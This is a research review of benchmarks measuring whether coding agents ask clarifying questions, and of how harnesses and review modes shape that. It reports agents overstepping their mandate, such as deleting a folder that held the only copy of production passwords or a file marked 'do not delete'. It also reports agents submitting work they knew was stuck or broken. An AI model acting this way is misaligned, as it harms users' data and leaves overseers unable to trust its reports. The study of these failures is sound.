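CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none. But the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of either model's questions. Real users may know more than they write in an issue, or less. If the chance of a usable answer were 0.37, the first upload question would still be just worth asking, with an expected benefit of 0.148 hours compared with 0.1 hours for asking.

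The rule may understate the harm of bad questions, which could mislead the agent as well as take up the developer's time. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version of their agent without the reward for answerable questions, it solved 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with distracting material. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the 12-point drop in solved tasks by itself.

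People can also give vague or inconsistent answers. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) varied how a simulated user replied in a benchmark of ambiguous general-knowledge questions. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked about one question per conversation when the user was cooperative and more than two when the user gave contradictory answers, yet its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick also needed more questions, but its success rate stayed nearly the same. An agent that gets a confused reply should therefore lower its estimate of $a$ before asking again. It may do better to build something easy to change and let the developer react to it.

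### Training an agent on what questions are worth

An agent could also learn the value of a question from experience, without estimating each term. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train a model by running it repeatedly from the same point in a task. In some runs it first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. If $Q$ is the average result with the question and $V$ the average without it, the question is worth

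$$g = Q - V.$$

A small second model learns to predict $g$ for new questions. The agent asks the question with the highest predicted $g$, but only if that prediction is above zero. The results also train the main model to choose better questions and use the answers better.

This separates useful questions from those that are merely informative. In the paper's example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but couldn't change the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline could. For the uploads, asking about the number of attempts is like asking about the airline, because the answer would change a number in the loop but wouldn't help the agent choose between the loop and the queue.

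The value $g$ also depends on what the agent does with the answer. Even a good question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer. In SWE-Clar, for example, models misstated 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them. The value also changes during training, as the agent gets better both at using answers and at managing without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the second model partway through training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

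With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 64%, compared with 50% for the next-best method. Some other leads were under one point, which is within the variation between runs. The users were simulated, and none of the four benchmarks involved coding. Applying the method to coding would require running long tasks many times from the same point, with a known correct answer. That's possible on a benchmark but hard with real developers, who can't answer the same question twice as if for the first time.

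### Learning what a developer usually means

An agent that remembers a developer's earlier answers may not need to ask again. For example, "normalise this column" could mean rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, or expressing each one as a distance from the average. A data scientist who has always used the second meaning probably intends it this time too.

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 300 short programming tasks, using simulated users who each left out the same kinds of information every time. The models attempted the tasks first with no history and then with records of five earlier sessions with the same user. History raised the share of tasks they solved in their first reply by 15.6 percentage points on average. The share they eventually solved rose by only 6.8 points, so the main benefit was fewer rounds of conversation.

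Much of that benefit didn't come from knowing the user. In a separate test, the researchers gave three of the models sessions from other people:

| Model | Solved in first reply, no history | Other users' sessions | Same user's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's improvement came from seeing any completed sessions, whether or not they were the right person's. Only GLM-5.2 gained much from having the right person's history. The sessions may have given GPT-5.5 examples of how such vague requests usually turn out, or made it more likely to attempt an answer before asking. The tasks came from HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems from 2021, so a model that guessed early had a good chance of recognising the original problem.

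How the agent uses the history also matters. Xu and colleagues had a model first check whether the earlier sessions contained consistent evidence about what the user meant. If so, the model pointed the agent to the most useful session, and if not, it described what was still unclear. This raised GPT-5.5's first-reply successes from 31% to 44%. A general-purpose memory system, mem0, lowered them to 12%, perhaps because it stores facts about the user and doesn't record how earlier ambiguities were resolved.

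The simulated users were also more consistent than real developers, whose needs change from one project to the next. A dislike of new dependencies may carry over, but whether uploads must survive a restart depends on the product. If a developer has chosen simple loops in five earlier projects, the agent might reasonably estimate a 0.97 chance that a loop is enough. It could then skip the question for profile pictures, but should still ask about inspection records worth 40 hours of work.

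## Whether agents notice that they should ask

An agent can weigh whether to ask a question only if the question occurs to it. If it never considers what happens when someone closes the application halfway through an upload, it will build the upload loop without weighing whether to ask. To ask well, an agent must notice that information is missing, ask a question that will elicit it, and use the answer.

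A model can have some of these abilities and lack the others. One request in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, was to "organize" a list of records. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting the list and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder noticed that something was missing but asked about the structure of the items and the ID before asking about the order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking.

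### Testing the three abilities separately

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested all three with six models from 2024 and 2025. They had GPT-4o write a short version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail, such as error messages and code. GPT-4o also played the user. It answered questions only from the full issue, and if the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

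One study tested whether agents notice that they should ask by giving them a mix of full and shortened issues and letting them choose whether to ask. The neutral instructions allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest described asking as critical to success. The table counts a missed question when the agent didn't ask about a shortened issue, and a needless question when it asked about a full one.

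| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger instructions often just changed how often an agent asked, regardless of the issue. Llama went from asking about roughly half of both the full and the shortened issues to asking about nearly all of them, so it never really told the two apart. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reduced both kinds of error, asking about full issues and failing to ask about shortened ones.

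The shortened issues had less detail than most vague issues that people write, which tend to include some code or an error message, so real gaps may be harder to spot. However, the test counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, which could penalise an agent for reading the code first, even though that is often sensible.

In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask. Qwen 3 Coder, which had never asked when it had the choice, got more new information from the user than any other model. It could evidently write useful questions, but it needed about six per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from four, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama asked questions so general, such as whether there were any workarounds, that the answers added little.

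With the user's answers, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 89% as many issues as it did with the full descriptions. The figure was 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama. Qwen sometimes made poor use of the answers, such as by searching the code for the files to change after the user had told it which ones they were.

### Hidden facts that agents can't guess

An agent can sometimes fix a shortened issue without asking, because the missing information is in the code. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tried to prevent this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They withheld three to five facts from each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database-query tasks. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Other tasks contain two rules that contradict each other.

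The agent has a tool for asking a human, but a language model with a list of the hidden facts answers the questions. If a question targets one of those facts, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the tool, but that at least one model could usually solve once it had all the answers.

Agents find most of the gaps only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 63% of the hidden facts when it could look at the database and 11% when it could not.

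The next table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

The benchmark also has a score for selective asking, called Ask-F1. If $P$ is the share of an agent's questions that hit a hidden fact and $R$ is the share of hidden facts it asked about, then

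$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Ask-F1 is low if either precision ($P$) or recall ($R$) is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five facts has $R = 0.8$ but $P = 0.08$, so it scores about 0.15. The best scores were 62% on the database tasks (Claude) and 42% on the programming tasks (Gemini). Ask-F1 gives every fact the same weight, which is reasonable here because an agent needs all of them to pass.

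Pass rates fell so far partly because missing a single hidden fact is enough to fail a task, so a model can ask about most of the facts and still fail most of the tasks. Claude asked about 62% of the hidden facts in the database tasks, which contain about four each. An agent that finds each of four facts with probability 0.62 finds all four in 15% of its attempts. It has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which happens to match Claude's pass rate. The same calculation matches Gemini's pass rate of 34%, but it gives far too low a figure for the GPT models, whose successes may have come mostly from tasks with more obvious gaps.

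Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed a gap. By contrast, in 45% of the Claude failures that the classifier labelled as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway without asking.

### Getting agents to ask more

*HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), ran these tasks in commercial harnesses, including Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. With default settings, the agents seldom asked. Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents can ask well enough, but don't know when to. The agents also failed differently depending on the harness. In Codex, for example, GPT-5.5 often submitted its work despite visible errors, while in the original benchmark's harness it did much less checking.

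Stronger instructions helped Codex much more than Claude Code. When Codex was told that it must ask and would fail otherwise, its pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's pass rate started at 3% and never exceeded 15%. It responded better to being told that even an implicit answer in the code wasn't good enough, which removed its usual reason for not asking.

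Such instructions suit this benchmark better than they would a real project. Every task in the benchmark has several hidden facts, so telling an agent always to ask has little downside. When a request is already complete, the same instruction could produce five needless questions, and an agent that isn't allowed to rely on the code would have to ask about a job queue it had already found there.

Elfeki and colleagues also tried training. They rewarded Qwen3 32B, an open model, with 0.3 for each question that hit a hidden fact, and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model received a bonus equal to the share of hidden facts it had found. Leaving the bonus aside, a question with probability $p$ of hitting a fact is worth asking when

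$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) > 0,$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.25. In a task with four hidden facts, finding one more adds 0.25 to the bonus, and the threshold drops to about 0.15. This reward therefore teaches a model to ask even when the question will probably miss. A team that minds interruptions more would want a larger penalty.

After training, the model found more of the hidden facts, wasted fewer of its questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned a general ability to recognise when information is missing. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

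Models released since then do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, compared with 4% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These scores appear to be the same kind of pass rate as in the paper, since the older GPT models have matching scores in both. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% in the ranking, while the paper's results imply about 25%, so changes in testing may account for some of the improvement. Developers could also have trained their models on similar tasks, since two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public.

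Agents still seem to be worse at asking than at coding. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of long programming tasks, but the same model scores 57% on HiL-Bench.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent working on a fix may not check whether the request is complete. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster assigned these tasks to separate agents. One explores the repository and edits code, while the other watches its progress and decides whether information is missing. They tested this on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified issues.

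*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports revised figures for two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 54.8% of the issues when it couldn't ask, 61.2% when a single agent did both jobs, and 69.4% with the second agent, which is close to the 70.4% it resolved when given the full issues. Kimi K2.6 resolved 61.6% with one agent and 69.4% with two, compared with 72.8% when given the full issues.

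Claude mostly asked questions when the answers were useful. It asked on 69% of the issues. On the rest, it resolved 77%, the same as the version that couldn't ask, so not asking did no harm there. This and the overall results imply that, on the issues where Claude did ask, the answers raised its success rate from about 44% to 66%.

Kimi asked far more questions than Claude to reach the same overall result, averaging about 7.6 per issue across the whole benchmark compared with 2.1. If each question took the developer six minutes, as in the previous section's example, Kimi's questions would take about 45 minutes per issue and Claude's about 13.

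The second agent also led Claude to ask sooner. A single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when much of its work might already depend on a guess. With two agents, about 85% of the questions came in the early and middle stages.

A second agent helped less when Fang and colleagues tried one on short programming problems with four models in their CONTRA study. On average, the models asked 24% of the necessary questions, up from 19%, but only 33% of the questions they asked were necessary, down from 42%. Short problems have no history of commands and errors for the second agent to watch, which may explain why it helped less.

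### Better code doesn't mean better questions

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ClarifyCodeBench*, the benchmark behind that result, to study asking separately from coding. They deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and recorded the questions that would recover the missing details. The model can ask one question at a time before it writes the program.

Their main score rewards useful questions that come early. If a model asks $n$ questions about a problem with $K$ missing details, and $h_i$ is 1 when question $i$ recovers a new detail and 0 otherwise, the score is

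$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The problems had 1.65 missing details on average. If two details are missing, a model that asks one useful question and stops gets a perfect 1, even though it missed the other detail, while a model that asks a useless question, then a useful one, and stops gets 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. The score is therefore best read alongside the number of questions.

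| Model | TKQR | Questions asked | Passed, complete problem | Passed, details missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.21 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.12 | 0.24 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
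| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |

GPT-4o wrote the worst code, but its questions were better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's and about as good as GPT-5's. Extended reasoning didn't improve Claude's questions, but Claude was the only model run both with and without it, so this is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

Models rarely found every gap when there were several. With one detail missing, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. With two missing, the best asked about both only 8% of the time, and with three, almost no model found them all. Some kinds of gap were much easier to notice than others. Three of the models asked about two-thirds of the missing units of measurement, but no model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. A number without a unit looks incomplete, but a request to sort items or retry failed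 uploads can read well even when a detail is missing.

Newer models ask fewer unnecessary questions, but they aren't always better at noticing when they should ask. When the models in the CONTRA study simply had the option to ask, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 asked about the same share of the necessary questions. Only 21% of GPT-5-mini's questions were necessary, compared with well over half of GPT-5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32% of the necessary questions, about twice the share that either GPT model asked.

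Better questions didn't lead to much better programs either. CONTRA more than doubled the share of necessary questions that GPT-5.5 asked, but the model's pass rate rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. GPT-5.5 may already have been guessing many of the missing details correctly, perhaps because it had seen the original problems, which are public.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

In all of these tests, researchers created the gaps by removing or changing information. For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead used 163 real requests as people had written them. They compared each request with the project's discussion, tests and developer patch, and found an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per task. In one task, a program was removing spaces when it imported tab-separated files. One unstated requirement was that the fix shouldn't change how the program handled comma-separated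 files.

The agents used six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in three harnesses, and resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model traced each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Depending on the model and harness, agents failed because of missed requirements in 24.5% to 46% of all runs, and this was usually the most common cause of failure. Picking the earliest stage makes this share larger, because a run in which the agent both misunderstood the request and made a coding mistake counts as a missed requirement.

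The agents had nobody to ask, so the benchmark tests whether they can work out unstated requirements from the project. They were good at working out the general intent but worse at working out how the project organises its code. Agents in Codex picked up only 42% of the requirements about code structure and naming. Some of those requirements may be one developer's choices, and another developer might have accepted something different.

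### Lucky guesses and justified ones

Suppose two agents receive the upload request in a benchmark whose tests expect a loop. One reads the code, sees that the application uploads only profile pictures, and builds a loop because it decides that a lost upload would do little harm. The other builds a loop because it always builds the simplest thing, and both pass. If the tests in 80 out of 100 such tasks expect a loop, the second agent scores 80% without considering what the user needs. Training on those results would reinforce the habit.

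Elfeki and colleagues make the same criticism of existing benchmarks and address it by choosing facts that an agent has almost no chance of guessing. But they go too far in saying that an agent that succeeds without asking got lucky. As the previous section showed, guessing is the right decision when the agent has good evidence or a mistake would be easy to fix. Their benchmark can't reward such guesses because they deliberately left out the cases where guessing makes sense.

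A test could separate the two by giving the same request in several versions of a project. In the first, the code would show that the application uploads profile pictures. In the second, it would show that the application uploads inspection records that nobody can collect again. In the third, only the simulated user would know what the application uploads. An agent that always builds a loop would pass the first version and fail the second. In the third, an agent that never asks could succeed only by chance, and switching the user's answer between runs would show that it was guessing.

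### Questions nobody needed

An agent can avoid needless questions by rarely asking any. The CONTRA study included 80 complete problems, which agents could solve without asking anything. Claude Code, running Qwen3.8-27B, asked questions on only 5% of them, but it also asked only 6% of the necessary questions on the incomplete problems. OpenHands, running the same model, asked questions on 32.5% of the complete problems and asked only 8% of the necessary questions on the incomplete ones. Because the model was the same, some of the needless asking comes from the harness.

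The benchmarks probably overstate how many questions are needless, because they count a question as useful only if it addresses a gap on their own lists. A sensible question about something the researchers hadn't thought of gets the same reply as an unimportant one. In HiL-Bench, for example, asking whether the team accepts new dependencies would count as irrelevant unless that was one of the hidden facts.

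Simulated users also don't get tired of answering. A real developer who has already answered seven questions about one bug might answer the eighth carelessly or tell the agent to stop asking. The scores penalise a needless question by a fixed amount, if at all, and none of these tests measured how much of a person's time answering would take.

### Missing facts are not the same as design choices

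All of these tests are about missing facts or requirements, so they don't show whether an agent asks when the facts are clear but the design is still open. For example, someone may be able to tell the agent whether uploads must survive a restart. If the uploads must survive, the agent still has to choose between saving them in a file, adding a database table with a worker, or using a separate queueing service. Each option could pass the same software tests. The developer may care a great deal about the choice, or may have no preference until someone explains the options.

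The benchmarks exclude such choices almost by definition. HiL-Bench requires each hidden fact to have a single correct answer, and ClarifyCodeBench takes its answers from the deleted text. An agent could get a perfect score for asking on either test and still add a queueing service without checking that anyone wanted it. SWE-RPG includes some requirements about code structure, but it treats the developer's version as the right one and doesn't let the agent ask.

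The main benchmarks for clarification don't measure whether an agent asks before adding complexity, though a less prominent test may. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that an agent will consult anyone about the size of what it builds.

The nearest thing is a Claude Code plugin that Fang and colleagues built as part of CONTRA. After the agent finishes its work, the plugin reviews the changes and lists the decisions the request left open and anything the agent added beyond it. In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for the Brotli compression format to a Python library. It also introduced a new public name and advertised support for every other format that a dependency could handle. The plugin listed both additions for the developer to review.

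On 40 small tasks from real projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, of which 44% were missing from the agent's own account of its work. With the plugin, the agent also explained 46% of the decisions in its final reports, up from 3%, by stating what the request left open, what it chose and what it could have done instead. But a language model judged the reports, and no developer indicated which decisions they would have wanted to hear about. The plugin also lists decisions only after the code is written, so its output is more like a set of stated assumptions than questions.

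A proper test would need complete requests that both a small and a large design could satisfy, and a record of which designs the developer would accept. It would penalize an agent both for adding a queue the developer didn't want and for asking about a helper function nobody cares about. The record would be the hardest part to get, because developers often don't know what they would accept until they see it.

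## How the surrounding tool changes whether an agent asks

Most of the tests in the previous section gave agents a way to ask and a simulated user who replied at once. In everyday use, the harness determines whether an agent has either. Suppose a model working on the uploads suspects it should find out whether they must survive a restart. It can get an answer from the developer before continuing only if the harness gives it a way to ask, passes the question to someone who is there to answer it, and pauses the work until the answer arrives.

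### From a doubt to an answer

A model can write a question as ordinary text and stop there. That works in a conversation, but in an unattended run nobody may read the text for hours. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes three attempts to give Claude Code a better way to ask. The developers first added a list of questions to the tool that submits a plan, which confused Claude because the user's answers might contradict the plan submitted with the questions. They then told Claude to write questions in a special text format that the harness could turn into a menu, but Claude sometimes added sentences or left out options. Finally, they built a separate tool, AskUserQuestion, which shows the user several options and pauses the agent until the user picks one. They kept this version. Anthropic found that Claude used the tool readily but published no figures, so it's unclear how much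 more often Claude asks because of it.

Permission settings also affect whether Claude asks questions. Auto mode, the usual default in recent versions, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, according to Anthropic, though Claude still asks if the user's prompt relies on it asking questions. A stricter mode for automated runs, called "dontAsk", blocks the question tool even if the user has put it on the list of allowed tools. Turning off approval prompts doesn't necessarily turn off questions. When a company builds its own product on Anthropic's agent, questions still go to the company's program, which has to supply an answer, either by showing the question to a person or by generating a reply automatically.

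### What each kind of review shows the developer

Even if the agent never asks, the developer might discover its design during a review step. Suppose the agent has decided to build the upload queue. Claude Code's three kinds of review would show the developer very different things.

| Kind of review | What the developer sees of the queue | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | A written plan that should mention the queue | Before the agent edits any source files |
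| Approval of each action | Separate requests to create files, install a package and run commands | While the agent builds it |
| Automatic review | Usually nothing | After the agent has built it |

Of the three, only plan review presents the design as something to decide on. The developer can approve the plan, edit it or tell Claude what to change. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a plan may describe only the queue, in which case the developer has to realize that a loop was possible.

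Approving each action shows the queue only in fragments, after the agent has chosen the design.

Automatic review is mostly meant to catch dangerous actions. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request, destroy data or send secrets elsewhere. But edits to files in the project folder skip this check, apart from a few protected files. The agent could therefore write the worker, the table definition and the code that fills the queue without any review. Adding the package to the project's list of dependencies probably skips the check too, and the second model allows the installation of listed packages by default. It would likely not block anything until the agent tried to change the production database, after the queue was finished.

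Cursor uses a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small model that judges whether the user's request justifies an action, and is more lenient when little is at stake. The model can read files first, because a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way without interrupting anyone.

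Cursor reports that this model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. At some enterprise customers, roughly 40% of actions were previously blocked. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show how many interruptions the system prevents. Gomes and McPeak also give no figure for the harmful actions the system lets through in everyday use.

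Automatic review has the benefit of interrupting people less, but it also removes the hints about the design that approval prompts can give, such as a request to install a queueing package. It doesn't replace those hints with a question about the design.

### The same model in two harnesses

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents ask when a request for operations work is vague. They built 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, from documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools. Each task has 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 requests. The wordings vary in three ways:

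- how clearly they state the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely they identify the thing to change (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or production system (two levels).

The project and the correct action stayed the same across all 32. The harnesses ran every action without asking for approval, and a program then checked what had changed. If the agent hadn't acted, a language model labelled its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a dry run that changed nothing. A human reviewer checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

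In the table, an agent "overstepped" if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

| Harness | Model | Asked | Deferred | Acted correctly | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 7.0% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.7% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
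| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. The model mattered even more, since the rate of asking within OpenCode alone ranged from 1.7% to 38.3% across models.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex, but it overstepped in about a third of its runs in both harnesses. In Codex it stopped without asking less often (by about 12 percentage points), but it also acted correctly less often (by about 10). A question is more useful than a silent stop because someone can answer it, but the extra questions don't seem to have come in the cases that would otherwise go wrong.

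Ji and colleagues suspect the gap exists because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking questions. They call this a conjecture, and they didn't test it by adding the tool to OpenCode or removing it from Codex. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, and the model may work differently in Codex because OpenAI makes both. The paper's advice to choose a harness with a question tool is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that the tool itself makes an agent ask more.

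Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but hardly reacted to how much damage a mistake could do. They acted on 65.5% of requests where a mistake would stay contained and on 64.0% of those where it would spread. Under the rule for when a question is worth asking, they should have asked more when the possible loss was larger. Ji and colleagues think a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while danger alone doesn't suggest one. This is plausible but untested.

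It would also be a problem for the upload request, which names both an action and a target, because agents that don't react to the possible damage have little reason to ask about it. When the target was unclear in these tests, agents usually guessed wrong. They were right only 8.6% of the time when they acted on the least precise wordings, compared with 67.9% for the most precise. Overall, they overstepped in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27–46% of all runs. Two of the three models are small ones from 2025, so today's leading models may do better.

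### Twenty pairings of model and harness

With only five pairings, it's hard to separate the effect of a harness from the effect of the model in it. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models in each of four harnesses. Their 48 tasks range from repairing a Git repository to scheduling a meeting. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each pairing, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows how often each pairing asked for something on the incomplete versions.

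| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

On average, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses. Huang and colleagues report that asking varied more across harnesses than across models, but the reverse is true without NullClaw. The standard deviation of the asking rate is then 0.9 percentage points across harnesses and 2.7 across models.

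NullClaw's effect also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked almost 16 times as often there as in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked about half as often. A harness that makes one model ask more may therefore not do the same for another. The reason for NullClaw's high rate is unclear. Its settings restricted agents to their workspace, and the count includes requests for permission, so some of those requests may have been about access rather than the task.

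Nobody answered any of the questions, so the benefit of asking is an estimate. For each run, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and let $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. $F$ is the share of runs in which the same model and harness succeeded on the complete version of the task. The estimated result is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F.$$

A run that didn't ask keeps its own result. If an agent asked and left the task unfinished, but succeeded in two of its three runs on the complete version, the estimate replaces its 0 with 0.67. Averaged over all the pairings, this gives:

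| What was missing | Runs that asked | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 32% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 16% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 5% | 0% | 3.2% |

The estimates probably overstate how much real answers would help, because they assume an answer would restore everything missing from the request and don't account for any rule the agent broke before it asked. But the share of runs in which agents asked was measured, not estimated, and agents asked about a missing goal much more often than about a missing constraint.

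When a rule was missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the missing rule in every task they finished. The benchmark makes this hard to avoid. In the meeting task, the complete version forbids the agent from opening certain validation material. The other version omits that rule and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, so an agent that follows its instructions has no reason to ask.

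Missing constraints are still a serious problem for decisions about complexity. If the developer doesn't mention a constraint such as "no new dependencies", the upload request looks complete, and an agent that asks only when it can't continue will install the package.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also do more than the user asked. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user asked an agent to tidy a folder that contained two junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file in the folder, including the passwords.

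The benchmark has 500 harmless requests like this one. For each, Qu and colleagues listed in advance the actions that would go beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting a particular file or searching the command history for passwords. A program checked the agent's actions against the list. The researchers ran about 7,500 tests in four harnesses with six models, three of which ran in every harness. The table shows how often those three models took a listed action.

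| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The rates in the first three harnesses, which Qu and colleagues call permissive, ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. The 27.7% is an outlier, as the other 11 pairings of a model with a permissive harness all had rates below 17%. Agents in OpenHands completed about 75% of their tasks, slightly more than agents in the other harnesses, so their lower rates didn't come from doing less work.

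Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates to OpenHands's policy of asking the user before continuing. The measurements don't support this explanation very well, because the researchers switched off confirmation prompts in all the harnesses, including OpenHands. In one OpenHands run, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" without asking. The difference between harnesses is large and appears with all three shared models, but something else could explain it, such as the harness's instructions or tools.

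A benchmark that counts only solved tasks would miss most of this. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the harness altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but altered the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Two harnesses can therefore have similar pass rates even if agents work very differently in them.

### Saying what the agent may touch

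In a separate test, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 requests. They stated what the agent was allowed to do in only one version of each. Everything else was identical, and all the runs used Claude Code.

| Model in Claude Code | Out of scope, with the statement | Out of scope, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
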